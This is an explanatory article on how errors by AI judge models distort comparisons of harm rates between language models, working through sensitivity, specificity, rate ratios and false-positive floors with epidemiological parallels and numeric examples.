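# When AI judges err differently on different models: biased comparisons of harm rates

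## What an AI judge measures when two models are compared

Developers of large language models, and the outside researchers who test them, often want to know which of two models produces harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement to self-harm, at a higher rate. Usually they send both models the same prompts and have a third AI model, the judge, label each output as harmful or not harmful. Using one model to grade another is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The evaluators then compare the models' harm rates, meaning the share of each model's outputs that the judge labels harmful. Like human graders, AI judges make mistakes. Some mistakes leave the comparison roughly intact, while others exaggerate, hide or reverse the difference between the models. The effect depends largely on whether the judge errs at the same rates on both models' outputs.

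### From prompts to a percentage

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They chose 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Each model answered the prompts as written, then answered versions the team had rewritten with known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. An ensemble of language models, calibrated against human labels, judged the responses by a written standard. Across all models, the ensemble judged 11.08% of responses to the plain prompts unsafe, and 18.65% of responses to the rewritten ones. The second figure is an attack success rate, meaning the harm rate on prompts written to elicit harmful output.

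There are usually too many outputs for people to judge. AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, has more than 24,000 test prompts for each language it supports. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checking the first judge by having a second regrade the outputs of nine models took 437,508 calls. At two minutes an output, that would take one person working full time about seven years. Evaluators use language models instead of human graders because they are cheap and can be run at scale, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

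Maple and colleagues list model development, deployment decisions, risk management and emerging governance requirements among the uses of jailbreak benchmarks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use attack success rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a mitigation has made a system safer. Developers publish similar comparisons when they release a model. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of part of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on requests that violate policy, 1.4 percentage points below that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The harmful-response rates are therefore about 2.2% and about 0.8%, a gap small enough to leave a judge little room for error.

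### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs and experts have labelled all of them, which in practice nobody can afford. The expert's label is the reference label. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on its reference label and the judge's verdict.

| | Reference: harmful | Reference: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the output | 360 | 96 | 456 |
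| Judge does not flag it | 40 | 9,504 | 9,544 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Every quantity needed for a single model comes out of this table:

- The true harm rate, a, is the share of outputs that the reference standard calls harmful: 400 of 10,000, or 4%.
- The observed harm rate, p, is the share that the judge flags: 456 of 10,000, or 4.56%.
- Sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags: 360 of 400, or 0.90.
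- Specificity, Sp, is the share of truly harmless outputs that the judge leaves alone: 9,504 of 9,600, or 0.99.
- The false-positive rate, F, is the share of truly harmless outputs that the judge flags: 96 of 9,600, or 1%. It equals 1 − Sp.
- Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, here 0.89.

J can also be written as Se − F, the rate at which the judge flags harmful outputs minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags outputs at random has a J of 0, whatever share it flags. Real judges can have a J far below 0.89. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark two small models' answers to mathematics and biology questions, and J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. Those judges had to recognise correct answers, which is a different task from recognising harm.

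The observed rate follows from the true rate in two steps. Of all the outputs, a share a is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of those, which contributes a·Se. The remaining share, 1 − a, is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction F of it, which contributes (1 − a)·F. Adding the two gives

p = a·Se + (1 − a)·F

and with the numbers in the table

p = 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.036 + 0.0096 = 0.0456.

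This is the rate one would expect on average. Any single run scatters around it, because a finite set of outputs is a sample.

Collecting the terms in a gives p = F + a·J, a straight line. It starts at F for a model that never produces anything harmful and climbs by J points for each point of true harm. Since J is below 1 for any imperfect judge, the measured rate rises more slowly than the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that the judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below F / (F + 1 − Se) and understates it when the true rate is above that point. For the judge in the table, the crossing point is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9.1%. In their example, which concerns the rate of correct answers, the judge wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so the crossing point is 75%.

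A raw percentage can be about right even when the judge gets many outputs wrong, because missed harms and false alarms cancel. In the table, the judge misses 40 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 96 harmless ones, for a net surplus of 56, or 0.56 percentage points. A reader can't work out that surplus from the 4.56% alone. Fiedler notes that researchers often treat raw judge outputs as direct measurements and report them without correction or confidence intervals.

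### Differences and ratios

Evaluators compare two models' harm rates using either the rate difference, which is one rate minus the other, or the rate ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. The null value, which means the two rates are equal, is 0 for the difference and 1 for the ratio.

Maple and colleagues measure a difference, the "Resilience Gap", which is the rise in the unsafe-response rate from plain to jailbroken prompts. The rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points and a ratio of about 1.7. When rates are low, the difference and the ratio can leave very different impressions. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. The rate for Opus 4.5 is only 0.18 points higher than the rate for Sonnet 4.5, but 4.6 times as high.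 Refusal rates are not harm rates, but harm rates on recent models are just as low, and the same commentary puts Opus 4.5 at 99.78% harmless on violating requests.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an exact formula for how judge error affects the difference between two models' harm rates. A judge's net error on a model is its false alarms minus its missed harms, as a share of all outputs. In the table, it is +0.56 points. The observed difference equals the true difference plus the net error on the first model minus the net error on the second. Equal net errors therefore cancel, however large they are, while even a small net error on only one model shifts the difference by its full amount. As a result, an accuracy figure that pools both models' outputs cannot show whether the comparison is sound.

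### The epidemiological parallel

This algebra comes from epidemiology. Crayton traces the treatment of unequal misclassification back to papers by Bross in 1954 and by Copeland and colleagues in 1977. An epidemiologist wants to know whether people with some exposure, such as smoking, develop a disease more often than people without it, and has only an imperfect test for the disease. In a comparison of models, each output corresponds to a patient, the model to the exposure, harmfulness to the disease, and the judge to the diagnostic test. The formula for p also appears, in other letters, in *Information bias*, a chapter that Leslie Stayner, Neil Pearce and others wrote for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, where it relates the share of people who seem to have had an exposure to the share who really had it.

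Much of the IARC chapter deals with errors in measuring exposure. People misremember what they ate or worked with, relatives answer on behalf of the dead, and researchers assign everyone in a job the same dose. The chapter treats misdiagnosed disease as perhaps the less common problem in cancer research. An evaluator comparing AI models has the advantage of knowing which model wrote each output, so all the misclassification is in the outcome, which is the judge's verdict. The evaluator can also give both models identical prompts, whereas a cancer researcher cannot observe the same person as both a smoker and a nonsmoker over the same thirty years.

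The question of whether a test works equally well in both groups applies in full to AI judges. In IARC's example, women who work night shifts may go to fewer breast-cancer screenings, so that doctors miss more of their cancers. Epidemiologists call this differential error, and a judge has it when its sensitivity or specificity depends on which model wrote the output.

### The quantity and its measurement

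Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft first ask what the percentage is a percentage of. They borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimand, the quantity one wants to know, and an estimate, the number a study produces. In their example of a drug trial, 65% of treated patients and 40% of controls survive three years. The treated patients in the trial survived at a higher rate, but the claim that the drug is better concerns patients outside the trial and depends on three-year survival being the right measure.

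An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. Its estimand is the probability that a model's response meets a stated criterion of harm, for requests drawn from a stated population under stated attack conditions. On this account, two attack success rates support a conclusion about safety if their estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those estimands (measurement validity).

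The first condition can fail even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that gave one jailbreak a success rate of 89% and a rival 31% on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The first figure counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the second used a single response per prompt. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The team then sampled a smaller model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times per prompt on another set of prompts, without a jailbreak, and reached a success rate of 83%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives a newer example, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These three rates are all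 valid, but they measure different quantities.

The choice of prompts matters in the same way. Of ten "harmful" prompts about political activities in one well-known jailbreak study, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that compliance would clearly break the stated policy for only one. Seven were borderline, and complying with the other two would not break the policy. Even if a judge labeled compliance with those prompts perfectly, the result would be a poor measure of safety. Crayton ran into a related problem in an experiment on whether models invent details about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. One of the prompts told the model to assume that the thing existed, so inventing details was a way of following instructions. Better scoring cannot make that condition comparable with a neutral one.

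The judge matters for the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the evaluator cares how an expert applying the policy would rule on each response, and that the judge stands in for that expert. Using the same judge for both models does not ensure that it matches the expert equally well on both.

### Whose definition of harm

The "true harm rate" is therefore the rate according to some criterion. Sensitivity and specificity are undefined until someone sets that criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies seldom do, so it is unclear what judges' published accuracy figures measure.

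A judge that uses a different definition of harm can look exactly like one that makes mistakes. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of the safety filters that developers put around models, four judges scored the same stored responses to a coding attack and reported different attack success rates. They disagreed about responses with working code that reproduced the structure of an attack but left out the harmful part. It is defensible either to count such responses as successful jailbreaks or to exclude them.

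Suppose that 400 of 10,000 outputs are harmful on the narrow definition, and that another 300 contain only the frame of an attack, which counts as harmful only on the broad definition. A judge that applies the broad definition perfectly flags 700 outputs. Against reference labels written to the broad definition, its sensitivity and specificity are both 1. Against narrow labels, it has 300 false positives among 9,600 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of 3.1%, and the observed harm rate is 7% where the "true" rate is 4%. If one of the two models tends to produce such frames and the other refuses outright, the choice of definition alone will widen or narrow the gap between their measured harm rates.

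If the judge is making mistakes, the remedy is a better judge or a statistical correction. But if the judge and the expert define harm differently, someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful, preferably in writing and before anyone has seen the results. Reading the outputs on which they disagree will often show which problem it is, since a difference in definition tends to produce disagreements of one recognisable kind.

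The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge found that attacks succeeded on 24% of prompts for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge found 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Without reference labels, we can't tell from these rates which judge ranked the models correctly, or whether both were measuring the same thing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), changing the judge shifted a model's rate of appropriate answers by up to about 20 points on identical text.

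Adding judges and taking the majority does not supply the missing reference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds no consistent link between judges' agreement and their accuracy across 100 harmful behaviours. Crayton states that neither of the two language models that supplied the reference labels in that experiment provides ground truth, even though they agreed on 94 of the 96 responses in one subset.

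Human labels are better because a person can apply the policy the evaluator means, but people also disagree. Maple and colleagues found that their human raters agreed more than expected, and still list higher agreement as a goal for the benchmark's next version.

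## When the judge errs equally on both models

A judge errs equally on two models when it has the same sensitivity on both and the same specificity on both. Epidemiologists call this nondifferential error. It usually makes the measured gap in harm rates smaller on average than the real one, but the safer model still looks safer. This effect is called bias toward the null, and some epidemiologists have complained for decades that colleagues invoke it where it does not hold. Many of the exceptions they raise don't apply to AI models, because there is no doubt about which model wrote an output, but several still do.

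### What has to be equal

van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the exact condition. For each true state of the outcome, the probability of recording that state correctly must be the same constant at every level of the exposure. With the judge as the test and the model as the exposure, this comes to two equations:

P(flagged | harmful, model A) = P(flagged | harmful, model B) = Se

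P(flagged | harmless, model A) = P(flagged | harmless, model B) = F

Sensitivity and specificity are each conditional on whether the output is actually harmful, so neither is the same as overall accuracy. Suppose the true harm rates are 40% for model A and 20% for model B, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on each. The judge is then right about 86% of A's outputs and 88% of B's. Accuracy differs only because A produces more harmful outputs, which this judge is more likely to misclassify than harmless ones.

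The share of flags that are correct can mislead in the same way. Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* that this share depends on how common the condition is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay constant. In the example, about 16% of the flags on A are false alarms, compared with 33% on B. An evaluator who read only the flagged outputs might wrongly conclude that the judge was harder on B.

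Equal error rates also don't guarantee equal net errors, which Crayton's formula uses to calculate the observed difference. On model A, the judge's false alarms amount to 6% of all outputs and its missed harms to 8%, a net error of −2 points. On model B, they amount to 8% and 4%, a net error of +4 points. As a result, the models' observed harm rates are 6 points closer together than their true rates. When an imperfect judge has the same error rates on both models, its net errors match only if the models' true harm rates are equal.

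Hiding a model's name from the judge does not guarantee equal error, because the model's style and typical failures remain in the text. Van Smeden and colleagues include a version of the opposite belief in their five myths about measurement error, that people who record an exposure without knowing the outcome must make nondifferential errors. Their counterexample is family history of disease. People with a strong family history may recall it more accurately, and they are also at higher risk, so the error depends on the outcome even though nobody knew the outcome at the time.

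### Why the gap shrinks by a factor of J

The formula for the observed rate, p = F + a·J, applies to each model:

p_A = F + a_A·J

p_B = F + a_B·J

If the judge errs equally, F and J are the same numbers in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first removes F:

p_A − p_B = J·(a_A − a_B)

In the example, F is 0.10 and J is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. The observed rates are

p_A = 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.38

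p_B = 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.24

so a true gap of 20 points appears as a gap of 14. The floor of 10 points that false positives put under both rates drops out of the subtraction. False positives still do damage, because they lower J. A judge that misses 30% of harmful outputs and never raises a false alarm has a J of 0.70, and so does a judge that misses nothing and flags 30% of harmless outputs. Either would turn the 20-point gap into 14.

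Collecting more outputs does not recover the missing 6 points. As van Smeden and colleagues explain, a larger sample brings an estimate closer to its expected value under the error, but not necessarily closer to the truth. With a million outputs from each model, the evaluator would still get 14 points, with a very narrow confidence interval.

The factor J also makes it risky to compare gaps measured by different judges. A judge with a J of 0.40 would measure a true gap of 30 points as 12, which looks smaller than the 14 points in the example.

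In 1904, half a century before Bross's paper, Charles Spearman published a formula for how much unreliable measurement weakens a correlation. Van Smeden and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues, on bias in relative risks, among the sources for the distinction between nondifferential and differential error. Regulators still use the rule that nondifferential error shrinks associations. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the agency's own assessments, states the rule for errors in exposure, "with some exceptions", and adds that the shrinkage matters most in studies that find weak associations.

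In medicine, the closest parallel to a judged model comparison is a drug trial that sorts patients into responders and non-responders, where the only error is in who counts as a responder. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes two cases in which this kind of error led to a clear underestimate of the treatment effect, whether analysts measured it as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

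### Ratios and odds ratios

The observed rate ratio in the example is 0.38 / 0.24, or about 1.6, where the true ratio is 2.0. This shrinkage does not follow from J alone. Dividing one line of the algebra by the other and rearranging gives

observed ratio = (F × 1 + J·a_B × true ratio) / (F + J·a_B)

The observed ratio is a weighted average of 1 (the null value) and the true ratio, with weights F and J·a_B, here 0.10 and 0.14. It therefore lies between the two. It moves toward 1 as the false-positive floor grows relative to model B's true rate, so false positives distort ratios most when harmful outputs are rare.

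If F is zero, all the weight is on the true ratio, so the observed ratio is correct however many harmful outputs the judge misses. CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias*, an entry in an online reference for clinical researchers, gives this as the one exception to the shrinkage. The odds ratio and the difference between the rates still shrink when the judge misses harmful outputs.

The odds of harm are the harm rate divided by the harmless rate, and the odds ratio is one model's odds divided by the other's. In the example, the true odds ratio is (0.40/0.60) / (0.20/0.80), or 2.67, and the observed one is 1.94. The odds ratio equals A's harm rate over B's, multiplied by B's harmless rate over A's. The judge's errors shrink the first ratio from 2.0 to 1.58 and the second from 1.33 to 1.23. Because both move toward 1, their product must too.

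| Judge | Se | Sp | Observed rates | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% and 20% | 20 points | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Misses harms only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 32% and 16% | 16 points | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| False alarms only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 46% and 28% | 18 points | 1.64 | 2.19 |
| Both errors | 0.80 | 0.90 | 38% and 24% | 14 points | 1.58 | 1.94 |

Whether the ratio stays correct depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. The judge that only misses harms gets the ratio of harm rates right. But developers often publish the share of harmless responses, and a missed harm is a false positive in that share. With this judge, A's measured harmless rate is 81% of B's, when the true figure is 75%.

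Carabali (2025), in *Measurement Error*, lecture slides from McGill University, gives an epidemiological example with the same J. Exposure is present in 80% of patients and 50% of healthy controls, an odds ratio of 4.0. With a questionnaire that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the measured rates are 76% and 55%, and the odds ratio falls to 2.6. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, again 70% of the true gap. The questionnaire misclassifies exposure rather than the outcome, but the arithmetic is the same.

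### Premises, and the exceptions that remain

The algebra requires that the outcome be either harmful or harmless, that the judge's error rates be identical on both models, and that J be above zero. The conclusion concerns the average over many repetitions of the evaluation, and people tend to infer too much from it about any single run. Epidemiologists add that errors in the outcome must be independent of errors in recording the exposure.

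This last condition causes much of the trouble in medicine but almost none here. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a review of occupational and environmental studies, gives the example of people who report both their exposure and their illness on one questionnaire. Someone who exaggerates one may exaggerate the other, and these linked errors can create an association. When the evaluator's own records show which model produced each output, there is no exposure error for the judge's error to depend on. Those records also rule out the exceptions that come from sorting people into the wrong one of several exposure levels, even when the evaluator compares five models instead of two.

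False differences can still arise when an AI system also assigns the groups. An evaluator might ask whether a model gives more harmful replies to hostile users than to friendly ones, and use one judge to label both the users and the replies. If slang leads the judge to mislabel both in the same conversations, the results will show a link that isn't there. Van Smeden and colleagues note that misclassifying a confounder, meaning a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the groups, can push a result in either direction. Giving both models identical prompts removes that problem, but it returns in comparisons on real traffic, where each model has different users and the evaluator must adjust for the kind of request.

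The most fragile assumption is that the error rates are identical. In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) stress that the published rules assume exact equality, and that small departures from it can produce substantial bias away from the null. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008), by three of the same four researchers, gives examples in which nearly equal error rates did not guarantee bias toward the null.

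The premise about J fails only for a very poor judge. If J is zero, every gap disappears. If J is negative, the gap changes sign. Suppose a judge reacts to alarming vocabulary and flags 40% of harmless outputs but only 30% of harmful ones. It would give model A a rate of 36% and model B a rate of 38%, and so rank them in the wrong order. A negative J seems unlikely over a whole benchmark, but Fiedler measured values as low as 0.09, and a judge that does well overall could still have a negative J on a category of subtle cases.

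The assumption that the outcome has only two values fails more often than one might think. Suppose the judge sorts replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and its only error, on every model, is to label 30% of fully compliant replies as partial. Two models both comply partially 10% of the time, but one complies fully 40% of the time and the other 10%. Their measured rates of partial compliance will be 22% and 13%, a gap of 9 points, though the true rates are equal. Merging the two kinds of compliance into one "harmful" category removes this error, since the judge never confuses either with refusal.

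If the judge gives numerical severity scores and its errors average out to zero, the errors add noise to the difference between two models' mean scores but do not shrink it. The comparison can become biased, however, when the evaluator turns the scores into labels. Suppose a judge's score is always 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal chance, on any output from any model, and outputs scoring 5 or more count as harmful. Model A is harmful 20% of the time, always with a true severity of 8, and model B is harmful 40% of the time, always with a true severity of 6. Harmless outputs have a true severity of 2. The judge flags all of A's harmful outputs, half of B's and no harmless ones, so it reports 20% for both models. IARC similarly notes that cutting a continuous measurement of exposure into categories can turn nondifferential error into differential error.

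Counting a prompt as a success if any of several responses is harmful has a similar effect. Suppose a judge catches each harmful response with 50% probability, independently of the others, and raises no false alarms. It flags a prompt 50% of the time if one of the prompt's ten responses is harmful, and 99.9% of the time if all ten are. The judge's sensitivity per response is the same for every model, but its sensitivity per prompt is higher for a model that fails consistently than for one that fails occasionally.

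Finally, equal error can distort how the gap between two models appears to change across prompt types. Suppose model A's harm rate is twice model B's on both plain prompts (4% against 2%) and jailbreak prompts (40% against 20%). With the judge from the main example, the measured ratio is 1.12 on plain prompts and 1.58 on jailbreak prompts. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that A's disadvantage is concentrated in jailbreaks. Van Smeden and colleagues warn that any kind of measurement error can bias estimates of such differences between groups, known as interactions, toward or away from the null.

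### A single run can land anywhere

Bias describes the average result, and single studies can stray from it. In one setting, Jurek and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 10,000 people each, half of them exposed. The risk of disease was 1% without exposure and 1.5% with it, a true ratio of 1.5, and the studies identified exposure with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. The average observed ratio was 1.28, as the rule predicts. But 19% of the studies found a ratio above 1.5, and 9% found one below 1, which would suggest that the exposure was protective.

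Results vary by chance because the sample may contain an unusual number of harmful outputs and because the judge may do better or worse on it than its long-run rates. Jurek and colleagues note that even when the process errs equally on average, the errors in any one dataset will most likely be unequal. A judge with a true sensitivity of 0.80 on both models might easily catch 30 of one model's 40 harmful outputs (75%) and 17 of the other's 20 (85%).

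Chance matters less as the groups differ more and the outcome becomes more common. When the baseline risk was 10% instead of 1%, practically every simulated study gave an estimate between 1 and 1.5. The simulations concern errors in exposure, and the team cautions that the details may not carry over to other conditions, but the same reasoning applies to a judge. In the example with true rates of 40% and 20%, an evaluation with 100 outputs per model would find a difference of 14 points on average. By a normal approximation that treats outputs as independent, it would find a difference larger than the true 20 points in about 18% of runs and rank the models in the wrong order in about 1.5%. With 1,000 outputs per model, the difference would exceed 20 points in about 0.2% of runs.

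People have misread the rule this way since at least 1958. According to Jurek and colleagues, two researchers that year applied it to a single hypothetical result about circumcision and cervical cancer. They claimed that nondifferential error would have masked the true association, which they could not have known. Jurek and colleagues say that, unless the confidence interval is very narrow, one can conclude only that the result is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate, and only when the net bias from all sources is toward the null.

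Publishing only significant results makes this worse. Van Smeden and colleagues warn that significant effects selected from imprecise, error-prone data tend to be substantial overestimates. In the example, with 50 outputs per model, only about a third of runs would reach significance at the 5% level. Those runs would report an average gap of about 24 points, larger than the true gap, even though the judge's errors shrink the measured gap on average.

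### What equal error leaves intact, and what it costs

If J is above zero and the judge's error rates are the same for every model, a higher true harm rate always means a higher expected observed rate, so the expected observed rates rank the models correctly. The judge in the example would turn true rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% into 13.5%, 17%, 24% and 38%. The relative sizes of the gaps also stay the same. In both the true and the observed rates, the gap between the last two models is twice the gap between the middle two.

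An ordinary significance test for any difference between two models also remains valid. If their true rates are equal, their expected observed rates are equal too, so the test will raise a false alarm no more often than its significance level allows.

A real difference becomes harder to detect, though. With 100 outputs per model, the gap between 40% and 20% would be significant in about 89% of runs with a perfect judge and about 58% with the imperfect one. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 80 outputs per model with the perfect judge and about 170 with the other. The required sample grows roughly as 1/J², so a judge with a J of 0.14 would need about fifty times as many outputs as a perfect judge. Van Smeden and colleagues give the same order of magnitude for studies with very unreliable measurements. Wang and Gustafson (2014), in *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal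 Exposure Variable*, likewise find that for exposures with ordered levels, nondifferential error always reduces the power of a general test.

A judge that errs equally on both models can weaken the evidence for a difference between them even when it narrows the confidence interval. In the example, the judge whose only errors are missed harms gives a standard error of 5.9 points, against 6.3 for a perfect judge, because lower rates vary less. But the gap shrinks proportionally more, from 20 points to 16.

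Lower power also makes rankings less reliable. If two models have true rates of 5% and 10%, and each is judged on 264 outputs (the number of prompts in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark), the imperfect judge would rank them in the wrong order in about 13% of runs, compared with about 1.4% for a perfect judge.

Equal error shrinks differences, but this does not prove that an observed difference is real or that the true difference is larger. Greenland and Gustafson (2006), in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*, argue that allowing for the error does not make the direction of an association any more certain. Suppose J is known and there are 100 outputs per model. The observed gap of 14 points has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so it is 2.2 standard errors from zero. Dividing by J corrects the gap to 20 points but also increases the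 standard error to about 9.2, so the corrected gap is still 2.2 standard errors from zero. An evaluator who corrected the gap but kept the old standard error would wrongly report a gap of 3.1 standard errors.

### When shrinkage favours the developer

Researchers tend to treat bias toward the null as a conservative error. Van Smeden and colleagues blame rules of thumb like this for making epidemiologists tolerant of measurement error. About half of the articles in leading journals mention it as a possible limitation, but few investigate it. Van Smeden and colleagues advise researchers not to make claims about the size or even the direction of the bias without correcting for the error or analysing it quantitatively.

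Whether shrinkage is cautious depends on what someone is trying to show. Van Smeden and colleagues note that in randomised trials, the effect of outcome error on the conclusions depends on whether the trial aims to show that a treatment is better, equivalent or no worse. Similarly, equal error makes it harder for a developer to show that a new model is safer, but easier to show that it is no more harmful than its predecessor. Suppose the developer will accept a rise of up to 5 points, and the true harm rate rises 6 points, from 10% to 16%. The judge in the example would report 17% and 21.2%, a rise of 4.2 points, and the new model would pass.

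## False positives and rare harms

When the true harm rates were 40% and 20%, equal judge error on both models reduced the measured ratio from 2.0 to about 1.6. Recent models often have harm rates below 1%. At those rates, false positives can push the measured ratio close to 1, even if the judge errs equally on both models. Almost every output is harmless, so a small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

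### The floor under both rates

Suppose model A produces harmful output 1% of the time and model B 0.1% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 2% on both, so J is 0.88. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the evaluator should expect about these counts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge flags | 90 | 9 |
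| Harmless outputs that the judge flags | 198 | 200 |
| All flags | 288 | 209 |
| Observed harm rate | 2.88% | 2.09% |

The judge is right about 98% of the time on each model. Model A's true harm rate is ten times model B's, but the measured rate is only about 1.4 times as high, because most of A's flags and nearly all of B's are false alarms.

False positives keep both observed rates at 2% or higher, which limits how much safer B can look. If B's true rate were 0.01%, the observed ratio would be 1.43, and if B were completely harmless, 1.44. A developer could eliminate a model's last harmful outputs and its benchmark result would barely change.

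As both true rates approach zero, both observed rates approach the false positive rate F, so their ratio approaches 1. With this judge, true rates of 10% and 1% give an observed ratio of 3.75, rates of 1% and 0.1% give 1.38, and rates of 0.1% and 0.01% give 1.04. The difference between the rates is distorted much less, because when the judge has the same error rates on both models, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J. For example, the true gap of 0.9 points between A and B appears as 0.79 points.

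The next table varies only the false-positive rate, keeping the true rates at 1% and 0.1% and the sensitivity at 0.90. The last column gives the number of outputs per model needed for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. These numbers come from a normal approximation, which is rough in the first two rows, where B would have only one to three flags.

| False-positive rate | Observed rates (A and B) | Difference | Ratio | Outputs needed per model |
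|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90% and 0.09% | 0.81 points | 10.0 | 1,180 |
| 0.1% | 1.00% and 0.19% | 0.81 points | 5.3 | 1,420 |
| 0.5% | 1.40% and 0.59% | 0.81 points | 2.4 | 2,380 |
| 1% | 1.89% and 1.09% | 0.80 points | 1.7 | 3,590 |
| 2% | 2.88% and 2.09% | 0.79 points | 1.4 | 6,060 |
| 5% | 5.85% and 5.09% | 0.77 points | 1.15 | 13,900 |
| 16% | 16.74% and 16.07% | 0.67 points | 1.04 | 48,500 |

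Even a false-positive rate (F) of 0.1% cuts the measured ratio roughly in half, because it is as large as B's true harm rate. The size of the effect depends on F relative to the lower of the two true rates. The required sample size also rises, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from run to run, and a higher F adds variation while hardly changing the gap between the measured rates.

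When the floor is high, an evaluator learns very little from a ratio close to 1. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* that an observed ratio of 1 does not imply a true ratio of 1. The judge in the last row would report a ratio of 1.04 on average for a tenfold difference, and two identical models could easily produce the same ratio by chance.

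Published harm rates for recent models are low enough for false positives to matter. The harmful-response rates for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 were about 2.2% and 0.8%, a ratio of 2.75. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 produced these figures and erred equally on both models. If it had no false positives, the true rates were about 2.4% and 0.9%. If its false-positive rate was 0.7%, they were about 1.68% and 0.11%, a ratio of 15. The published percentages are compatible with both cases. Apart from chance variation, the false-positive rate of such a judge can't exceed the lower observed rate, here 0.8%, as long as the judge is better than random.

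### Why missed harms leave the ratio alone

If a judge has no false positives and is equally sensitive to harm in both models, its estimate of the ratio of their harm rates is right on average, even if it detects only one harmful output in ten. Missed harms reduce both measured rates by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged, but false positives add nearly the same amount to both rates, which changes it.

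*A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) derives this result for studies that identify deaths by matching participants to a death registry, where a false positive is a match to a stranger's death. If the true risks are 10% and 5%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reduce the ratio from 2.0 to 1.46. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the observed ratio is still only 1.83 with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.999. Larger ratios lose proportionally more. With a sensitivity of 0.99 and a 10% risk in the exposed group, lowering specificity from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the observed ratio from 4.81 to 3.65 when the true ratio is 5, but only from 1.98 to 1.83 when the true ratio is 2.

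False positives matter little when the event is much more common than the false-positive rate, F. Moore and colleagues applied their formula to deaths among 85,203 people who had been in prison in New South Wales, where matching had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 99.7%. The adjustment raised the relative risk of death for men with a psychiatric hospital admission, compared with other men, only from 2.03 to 2.09. About 6% of the other men had died, roughly twenty times the false-positive rate of 0.3%.

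The best-known demonstration is a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues. Martin, in *Non-Differential Misclassification of Outcome*, explains its graphs, which show that the observed risk ratio falls steeply with small drops in specificity but depends little on sensitivity. For true risks of 5% and 2.5%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, Martin reads an observed ratio of about 1.2 from the graphs. The formula gives 1.3, which is still well below the true ratio of 2.0.

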